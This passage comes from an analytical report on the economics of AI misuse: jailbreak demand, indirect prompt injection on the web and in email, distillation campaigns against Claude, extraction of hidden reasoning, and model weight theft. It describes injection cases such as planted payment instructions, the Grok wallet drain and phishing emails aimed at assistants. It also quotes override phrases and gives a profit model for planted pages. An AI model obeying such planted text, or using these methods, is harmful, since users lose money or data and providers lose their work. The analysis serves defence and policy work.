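The case is evidence of demand for jailbreaks, although the customers wanted pictures and the developers included the jailbreak in a package. Open-weight image generators could already produce sexual images on a home computer, but some customers evidently preferred the commercial model, perhaps because its images were better or because they lacked the equipment or patience to run their own. An open-weight substitute therefore has to be convenient as well as capable to eliminate the market for a jailbreak.

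### When an open-weight model is good enough

Anyone can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that attackers will prefer modified open models to hosted ones whose providers keep improving their defences. Modifying a model is a fixed cost, whereas attackers must replace a jailbreak for a hosted model whenever the provider blocks it. Many criminals can avoid even the fixed cost, because other people have already published models without refusals.

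Some malware already uses open-weight models. LameHug, which steals data from infected computers, sends its questions to the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through a free online service, so its makers did not have to attack a leading closed model or steal access to one. Fishbein also found a server, open to anyone on the internet, running a small model whose makers had advertised it as uncensored.

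Van hamme adds that a successful jailbreak reveals little that a search engine or textbook wouldn't. That was a fair point about models that mainly answered questions, but someone who jailbreaks a model that can carry out tasks gets labour as well as information. In 2025, Michael Flossman of OpenAI said the company's cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities," according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. That description fits the 2026 cases less well. In one, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

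The value of the jailbreak then depends on how much of that labour an open model could supply. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap is still similar, open models gain a new ability soon after closed ones do. But the gap may be larger on particular tasks, and a criminal may lack the hardware to run the strongest open models.

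For phishing, translation and simple malware, the advantage of a closed model is now small. It is probably largest for long intrusions that the model runs mostly by itself, for finding and exploiting new software flaws, and for building large software systems. The behaviour of attackers gives some support to this list. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group probably would not have tried so hard if a free model had worked equally well.

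Someone may need a closed model only while building a tool. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic banned the account and stopped the development work, but the platform kept running.

The next-best option can also be a weaker model from the same company. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only older or smaller Claude models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In economic terms, the safeguard succeeded because it left the researcher with a much less useful substitute.

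Switching took almost no effort in another case. The developers of a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service set it up so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive competitor. They also tested the system to make sure that such questions no longer reached Claude. OpenAI describes a similar but slower response to a refusal. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

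Only one misuse case in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it was illicit distillation. The classifiers may have kept criminals out, or criminals may have found the older models good enough. Fable had also been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended. If attackers had found jailbreaks and were saving them for later, that misuse would not have appeared yet.

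### Cases that never reach a report

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they publish only a fraction of it. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. The table of eleven cases therefore can't show what share of AI crime involves a jailbreak.

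Documented cases probably overrepresent clumsy attackers, because someone who pastes a ransom note into a chatbot is easier to catch than someone whose jailbreak also avoids triggering the classifiers. Jailbreaks that take substantial resources to develop could therefore be more common than the reports suggest, especially among groups that can use them sparingly. Providers also have reasons to leave out the details of a method that worked, to avoid spreading it and to protect their reputations.

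Failed attempts are missing from the reports, which distorts the picture in the opposite direction. People who give up after one refusal do nothing worth investigating, so the reports over-represent people who persisted. Providers also have no records of what people do after moving to an open-weight model, or of criminals who use only open models, so closed models may look more central to AI crime than they are.

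The romance scammers may have earned thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI's main evidence for this is what they typed into ChatGPT, which the company could not verify.

Providers could answer some of these questions with records they already hold. They could randomly sample accounts that were refused help with fraud or hacking, and report how many stopped, how many tried again and how many eventually got what they wanted. Comparing those figures before and after a change to the safeguards would show whether the change had discouraged people or just made them rephrase, though not how many had switched to another model.

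## Observed attacks: prompt injection on the web and in email

Jailbreak attempts are mostly recorded in providers' private logs, but anyone can find indirect prompt injections on public web pages. Researchers can therefore count these attempts, including those that never succeeded, and compare them with attacks that work in the laboratory.

### What researchers can do

Researchers regularly take over AI agents. A team from Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to lift users' spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). In July 2026, four teams compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026). Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome browser agent and the memory that agents keep between sessions.

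Some of these attacks cost almost nothing per victim. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe testing an assistant that answers customers' questions in a bank's app. They sent €0.02 to a target account and put instructions in the payment's description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message inside the app. Reaching 10,000 customers this way would have cost €200 in transfers, and an attacker would also have had to collect their account numbers.

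### What two scans of the web found

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each match fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the results.

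Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text asking AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Owners who objected to AI visitors asked them to leave or, in one case, tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files on a user's computer. Its example of attempted data theft was a website owner's experiment. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

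The number of malicious cases rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Google explains the low sophistication of these attacks in terms of costs and benefits. Prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and attackers who hijacked an AI system often couldn't get it to do anything harmful reliably. Google expects more and better attacks because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI agents to reduce their costs.

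*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measures how common prompt injection is on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, and added matches from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from Common Crawl, about one in every 124,000 addresses searched there.

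| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

(The rows add up to more than 15,387 because some injections have several aims.)

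Nine of the 13 theft attempts were requests for an AI system's confidential instructions, and four were requests for other secrets. Site operators themselves placed about 80 percent of the injections found in Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it probably comes from owners who resent scrapers. The most common text tells an AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data but earn no one any money. Owners also use injections to catch bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word.

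Fifty-four templates account for 95 percent of the injections. Forcepoint, a security firm that ran its own search, thinks shared templates point to organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But people copying a well-known phrase from a blog would leave the same pattern, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. Of the year-old copies of pages they could find, 66 percent already contained an injection. A criminal losing money on an injection would have more reason to change it than a page owner, who can add a line of text and forget about it whether or not it works.

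These results fit the prediction that most injections on the open web will be crude text that benefits the attacker without any follow-up. There were more than a hundred attempts to promote something for every attempt to steal data. However, the 15,387 cases provide only limited evidence about criminals, because most of the people who planted the text apparently weren't trying to make money.

An injection that asks for data can also have a purpose other than theft. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services. A researcher who saw only the text of the prompts might well have counted them as attempted theft.

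Both scans probably miss the most skilful attackers. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and neither scan covered email. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give ordinary crawlers a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known English phrases, so they would have missed instructions that were disguised or written in other languages. The true number of attempted thefts is higher than 13, though nobody knows by how much.

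### How often models follow planted text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They picked 100 different injections at random, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model saw every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 trials (1.6 percent).

Small models that received the page as plain text followed the most injections, at 8 percent. Other models followed between 2.4 and 3.4 percent in that format. Plain text removes the code that shows which parts of a page are invisible to human readers, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. When the models received the page's code or a structured snapshot of the page, they followed about 1 percent or fewer. That difference somewhat overstates the protection these formats give, because some models could not handle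 the longer input and produced no usable summary.

The closed models followed injections in 0.6 percent of trials and pointed them out in a quarter. In six trials, a model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway.

An attacker's real success rate could be higher or lower than these figures. The sample is text people had put on the web, much of it crude, and a carefully designed injection might do much better. But the models only had to summarise a page, and a model that switches to German because of an instruction on a web page might still refuse to make a payment. Many agents also have no means of paying.

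### Signs of criminal interest

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in July 2026, describes a fake documentation page for programming software. Hidden text on the page told AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The attacker had filled the page with search terms to attract agents working on programming problems, and had ten online code repositories linked to similar sites. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so the attacker didn't depend on agents alone.

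Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make simulated payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid, two versions of Llama and two of Gemini. This shows the attack can work, but a real user might have set a limit or required approval for each purchase.

An executive at the firm told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small payments to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). If so, the limits greatly reduced the value of each successful attack, though they did not prevent the attempt.

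Zscaler's second case was a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency investments. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one and rank it first. None of the 26 models tested accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one, but two did without that comparison. The attacker presumably planned to steal from people whom AI assistants sent to the site.

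Some phishing emails now target both people and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda. The email had a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent and persuade them to open it. Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was.

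The hidden text adds almost nothing to the cost of a phishing email that the criminal was going to send anyway, so it can be worth including even if it rarely works, provided it doesn't make spam filters more likely to catch the email. Fooling the AI helps the criminal reach people, but the money still comes from the usual methods, stealing the recipient's passwords or infecting their computer. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found a similar case, a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

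Criminals can also buy tools for writing injections. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar invitations may be more useful to attackers than ordinary phishing invitations, because an AI assistant may read one before the user accepts it or clicks on anything.

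Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs. The generator, like the criminal chatbots, may not work. A working one would let one developer spread the cost of an attack over many criminals, as exploit kits do.

### Looking for losses

None of these reports confirms that anyone lost money to instructions planted on a web page or in an email. Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency wallet from the $3 licence scam and found payments, but they were larger than the page requested and may have come from earlier scams. The check could not detect card payments, so it doesn't prove that nobody paid.

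Zscaler's report on the two campaigns contains no evidence of financial losses, but an OECD database of AI incidents attributes losses to them. An AI system wrote the summary in that entry, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). A forecaster who simply counted entries in such databases would include thefts that may never have happened.

The clearest documented theft took place on X in May 2026, when an attacker sent a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's X account controlled a cryptocurrency wallet through a trading agent called Bankrbot. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its ability to make transfers, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The message then led Grok and Bankrbot to transfer tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000 (OECD,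 *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, 2026). About 80 percent of the money later came back, and the rest was in dispute.

This attacker tailored an injection to one agent that could spend a lot of money, as the density model predicts. If the attacker kept the disputed fifth of $150,000, the attack earned $30,000, as much as 10,000 sales of a fake $3 licence. One case does not show that attackers generally reserve tailored injections for valuable targets, especially since people are more likely to notice and report a large theft.

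### Why the experts rank it first

Security practitioners worry about prompt injection much more than recorded incidents would suggest. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a community that publishes guidance on AI security, put it first in its August 2026 list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. It would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

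Co-founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. But the practitioners' vote made up about 75 percent of the ranking and the incident data only 25 percent, Cyber Security News reports, so the first place mostly reflects what practitioners believe. They made the opposite judgement about misinformation, ranking it near the bottom although it was near the top of the incident record.

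OWASP says the count is low because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." If this is right, the low count reflects successful defence, and companies that relaxed their defences would soon suffer more attacks. The rival explanation is that criminals seldom try because the attack rarely pays. Proofpoint favours this view. It reasons that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while targeting people still works, though it calls this speculation. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, so it has no obvious commercial reason to play down the threat.

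The web scans help to separate the two explanations because they count planted text whether or not it works. If attackers were trying hard and failing, the scans should have found many serious attempts at theft, but they found very few, and those were crude. Strong defences are also unlikely to explain most of the low count, since researchers still succeed in attacking leading models. Even if those models were well defended, criminals should still be attacking weakly protected agents, as they do old unpatched software.

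Defences could still discourage attackers from trying. A criminal who expects the leading models to ignore planted text may never write any, and a company that limits what its agents can do leaves less to steal. The defences would then be part of the reason the attacks rarely pay, and both explanations would be true. The scans also provide little evidence about attacks on companies' internal assistants or email, where OWASP's practitioners may do most of their defensive work.

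The incident record also has problems. OWASP drew on a database of harm caused by AI and on public vulnerability databases, which list flaws reported by researchers as well as those used by criminals. And an injection that makes an agent delete files might end up in another category, such as excessive agency, which covers AI systems with more freedom or access than they need. Email providers and agent developers could help settle the matter by publishing how many injections they block and what those were meant to achieve. Millions of blocked attempts at theft would support OWASP, but if most were pranks and bot traps, as on the web, the economic explanation would look much stronger.

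### When a planted page would pay

The rewards may be small. Suppose 10,000 AI agents visit a malicious page, 500 of them (5 percent) can make payments, and each of those that follows the page's instructions pays the attacker $50. If 1 percent of the 500 comply, five agents pay a total of $250, and if 8 percent comply, 40 agents pay a total of $2,000.

The attacker has to subtract the fixed cost of developing the page and getting agents to visit it.

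| Fixed cost | Profit at 1% compliance | Profit at 8% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | −$2,750 | −$1,000 |
| $1,000 | −$750 | $1,000 |
| $100 | $150 | $1,900 |

The two rates come from the range in the summarising tests, so neither is a measured rate of payment. The lower one is probably more accurate for ordinary injections, because people are more likely to trust a leading model with their money than a small one. An attacker who tested a page on the most popular agents could succeed much more often.

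At a fixed cost of $1,000, the attack breaks even when 4 percent of the agents able to pay comply. If the cost falls to $100, it breaks even at 0.4 percent. Cheaper AI could therefore make the attack profitable even if its success rate doesn't improve, provided attackers can use the AI to write and test their pages. A $150 subscription to one of the criminal tools would pay for itself with 6,000 visits a month at 1 percent compliance, or 750 at 8 percent.

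Giving more agents access to money would change the result even more. If half of the visiting agents could pay, instead of one in twenty, the page would earn $2,500 at 1 percent compliance, which is more than it earns in the original example at 8 percent. An agent that can approve a $500 purchase is also a much better target than one limited to $5. The licence scam asked for only $3, so 10,000 visits, with one in twenty agents able to pay, would bring in $15 at 1 percent compliance and $120 at 8 percent.

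Even a profitable injection page won't attract criminals unless it earns more than ordinary phishing would for the same effort. Phishing would become less attractive if more people let AI assistants handle their email and stopped reading it themselves, because criminals would then have to get past the assistant to reach them. Injection could therefore become a routine part of phishing well before it pays as a separate business.

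## Observed attacks: copying models

A developer who wants the abilities of a rival's model can train its own model on the rival's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the weights. Distillation requires accounts, a supply of good questions and a decent model to train. It produces an imitation that is strongest at the tasks the copier asked about. Stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself, but requires breaking into one of a few well-guarded companies or recruiting somebody who works there.

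There is plenty of public evidence about distillation. Anthropic alone has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to rival developers. But as of December 2026, no developer of a leading closed model seems to have confirmed that its weights were stolen.

### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

The first detailed accusation came in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company said three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, aimed at AI agents' programming and use of software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for 3.4 million on a wider range of tasks, including data analysis and computer vision.

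DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges, about 150,000, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by rewarding its better answers. It also asked Claude for replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy the censors, probably to teach its own models to steer away from these subjects.

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers used proxy networks like those that serve ordinary resale customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with other people's. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model.

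Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accused. It also used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. But other American developers reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that month about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed.

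The copying continued after it became public. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Either most of these came after the letter, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

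The September report covers seven Chinese developers. It attributes 23 million exchanges over three months to Moonshot and 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. It also attributes 3.4 million over 17 days to Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) and 400,000 over 20 days to the phone maker Xiaomi.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued their own warning that month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They named five of the same developers, added StepFun, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Some of their dates are wrong. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The error doesn't undermine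 the whole advisory, but it is a reason not to rely on its details without other evidence.

### Other people's conversations

A developer can also train on other people's conversations with a model. Qian could not establish how often relay operators sell their customers' conversations, but Anthropic has since identified one buyer, SenseTime. The transcripts came from data vendors and recorded the conversations of people who had used Claude through intermediaries that kept copies.

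For a relay operator, these sales are almost pure profit, because its users have already paid for the conversations. The buyer needs no accounts and gets a varied set of real tasks, though it can't choose the questions. It also can't be sure which model answered them, since resellers don't always supply the one they advertise.

MiniMax started its own relay through a shell company instead of using a middleman, according to Anthropic. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations.

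Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi, and Moonshot kept at least some of Claude's answers for training. Unlike dishonest resellers, who profit by swapping in a cheaper model, Moonshot swapped in a more expensive one and got both an answer for the customer and a training example. Forwarding the requests also exposed customers' secrets to a foreign company. Anthropic found passwords, internal code and police surveillance data in the requests from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

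### The contest over hidden reasoning

Leading models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning trace shows false starts and corrections as well as the result, so it is better training data than the answer alone. Providers therefore usually show customers a summary and encrypt the full trace.

Copiers responded by trying to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort that began in early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

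In August, researchers showed that a weaker model could reveal the encrypted reasoning of a stronger one from the same company, a flaw that affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI blocked this route. In October, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had since found another, through a feature that condenses long conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not train a model on the exposed reasoning, so its work shows that a copier could have obtained the reasoning but not how much it would have helped.

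### Is it an attack, and does it matter?

In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI by denying that it had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This response doesn't address the later allegations about fraudulent Claude accounts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

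Some Western researchers object to the word "attack". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in *The Distillation Panic* (2026) that the word leads people to confuse a training technique that every developer uses with jailbreaking, false identities and breaches of contract. Lambert worries that this confusion is shaping laws that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models. Others see hypocrisy, since American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the web, sometimes perhaps unlawfully. These objections concern how much blame the copiers deserve, but give no reason to doubt the fake accounts, which a forecaster needs to count.

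The dispute over how much the data helps matters more for a forecast, because the answer determines what copiers stand to gain. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI put all the worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 at about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS adds that firms in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile.

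That argument would be stronger if distillation were expensive. A firm that spends a few million dollars on it needs only a small improvement in its model to recoup the money, so the spending doesn't show that the firm depends on the data. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

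Copiers can also use other models. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and that they may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. The blog Interconnected predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worse for China's independent AI firms than for its large technology companies. If so, Claude's answers are valuable to copiers only to the extent that they are better than the best free model's answers.

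### What a campaign costs

Lambert's estimate implies 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic's public price for its Opus models was $25 per million output tokens in early 2026, so an exchange would have cost roughly 23 to 63 cents. The last column of the table uses the usual price at Chinese relays, about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of usage.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Cost at the public price | Cost through a relay |
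|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | $35,000 to $94,000 | $5,000 to $13,000 |
| Moonshot, disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | $0.8 million to $2.1 million | $0.1 million to $0.3 million |
| MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | $3 million to $8.1 million | $0.4 million to $1.1 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | $35 million to $94 million | $5 million to $13 million |

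The estimates for February are probably high, because some of the tokens were input, which costs less than output, and some of the exchanges may have been with cheaper models. The estimate for Alibaba is less certain, because its exchanges may have been much longer or shorter than the earlier ones. None of the figures include staff costs.

A training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CNAS. If it costs $300 million, the three February campaigns together cost at most about 3 percent of that. Alibaba's campaign could have cost nearly a third of that amount at the public price, but only about 4 percent through a relay. Distillation reduces the cost of catching up, but the copier still has to train its own model.

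The three US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. At the prices in the table, 150,000 exchanges would add less than $100,000. The omission matters only if DeepSeek's earlier campaigns were far larger, or if the agencies are counting what the same data would have cost to produce without American models.

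Closing accounts adds little to these costs. Buying 24,000 accounts at $7 each, the median price of a stolen online account, would cost $168,000. CNAS found that one relay, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. If every account needed a verified identity at $30, the total would rise to $720,000. That might double the cost of the February campaigns at relay prices, but a company training a $300 million model could easily afford it. Identity checks would be more effective if the networks could not recruit enough people to pass them.

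### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the standard study of weight theft. It describes 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to exploiting a secret software flaw, and sorts attackers into five levels by the resources they could put into one operation.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
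| Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND paired each level with a set of defences that should stop most attackers of that kind. It judged that no developer could yet build the defences for the highest level. The budgets describe what each attacker can spend, not what a successful theft would cost. Still, the budget for a routine state operation is about what the three February campaigns would have cost at the public price, so cost alone doesn't explain why rivals choose distillation.

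The known thefts and leaks of weights are minor. In October 2022, intruders broke into NovelAI, a small company, and its image-generating model soon appeared online for free. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. A year later, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Nobody is known to have made much money from any of these files.

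Other thieves have taken secrets that could help a rival build a model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese companies. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies tried to use an unreleased Claude model rather than copy its weights. The record is consistent with the prediction that theft of a leading model's weights will be rare, but includes too few cases to test whether states and insiders make most of the attempts.

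### Why is weight theft rare, or unseen?

The simplest explanation is that theft is expensive and likely to fail. In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $10 million on distillation that will reliably bring in $50 million, or $10 million trying to steal a file worth $200 million. Distillation makes a profit of $40 million, and theft matches that on average only if it succeeds at least one time in four, even ignoring the risk of prison or sanctions.

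The file also loses value quickly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. A Chinese developer that stole today's best model would gain roughly seven months, unless it could learn enough from the file to speed up its later work.

Running the model also takes computing power. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's most advanced AI computing capacity and China has 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. A company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips, so a shortage would limit what it could earn from a stolen model. An intelligence service that wanted a few copies for hacking would not have this problem, so this explanation applies mainly to commercial thieves.

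The behaviour of Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek suggests that they don't have Claude's weights. A company with the weights could question Claude as much as it liked on its own machines, so it wouldn't need 151 million exchanges through fake accounts. It could freely read the reasoning that these developers worked hard to extract. It could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is more informative than the text that customers receive.

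A state could still have stolen a model and kept it from its country's companies. The state would have strong reasons to stay silent, and the victim might too. In early 2023 an intruder read discussions on OpenAI's internal messaging system but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

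Commercial rivals probably leave the weights alone mainly because distillation is cheaper. They demonstrably want Claude's abilities, and distillation carries little risk. If cost is the reason, better defences against distillation should lead to more attempts to recruit insiders or break into developers' networks. For states, the lack of reported weight theft is weak evidence either way.

### Defences and who pays for them

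Hiding the reasoning better seems to have made it much harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that a model trained on exact traces outperformed one trained on summaries, so copiers lose something valuable when they can't get the exact traces. The 0.2 percent figure covers only the methods OpenAI tested, and Xint had found a new method after the previous round of fixes.

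Honest customers lose the traces too, although they pay for the tokens. O'Shei argues that the full reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that without it a company may not stop an agent in time. The software firm Earendil complains in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that when part of a conversation is encrypted, a customer cannot easily give it to another provider's model to continue the work.

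Zhipu's campaign is the clearest case of substitution. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable, whose safeguards in this area are unusually strict, and gave up when this became too difficult. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, and Anthropic says they did so expressly because the safeguards were weaker. This partly contradicts the prediction that copiers will concentrate on the newest models.

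The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could work because a copier might spend heavily on training before noticing. But it could also harm honest customers whom the provider suspects by mistake, since they would have no way of knowing that their answers were worse. If the provider blocked their accounts instead, they would at least know to complain.

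Developers could detect more campaigns by comparing records, since a copier can spread its requests over several companies. CNAS wants the US government to confirm that this sharing doesn't break competition or privacy law. The main difficulty is that some cloud providers promise customers that the model's developer will never see their requests. Relaxing that promise would expose many companies' confidential work to catch a few copiers. Even then, the companies sharing records couldn't see a relay selling old transcripts to a developer in China.

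Just Security argues that technical defences will fail as long as copiers face almost no punishment, and proposes sanctions that escalate if the copying continues. Sanctions would make the expected punishment large enough to matter. They would also disrupt businesses that use Chinese models, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

Defences against weight theft inconvenience customers much less. RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer employees reach them and hardening the software used for access. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their servers. Because the weights are a large file, a thief then needs longer to copy them and is more likely to be caught. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. These defences mainly affect the developer's own researchers, who need access to the weights for their experiments and have to work more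 slowly.

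## What it costs to break a safeguard in controlled tests

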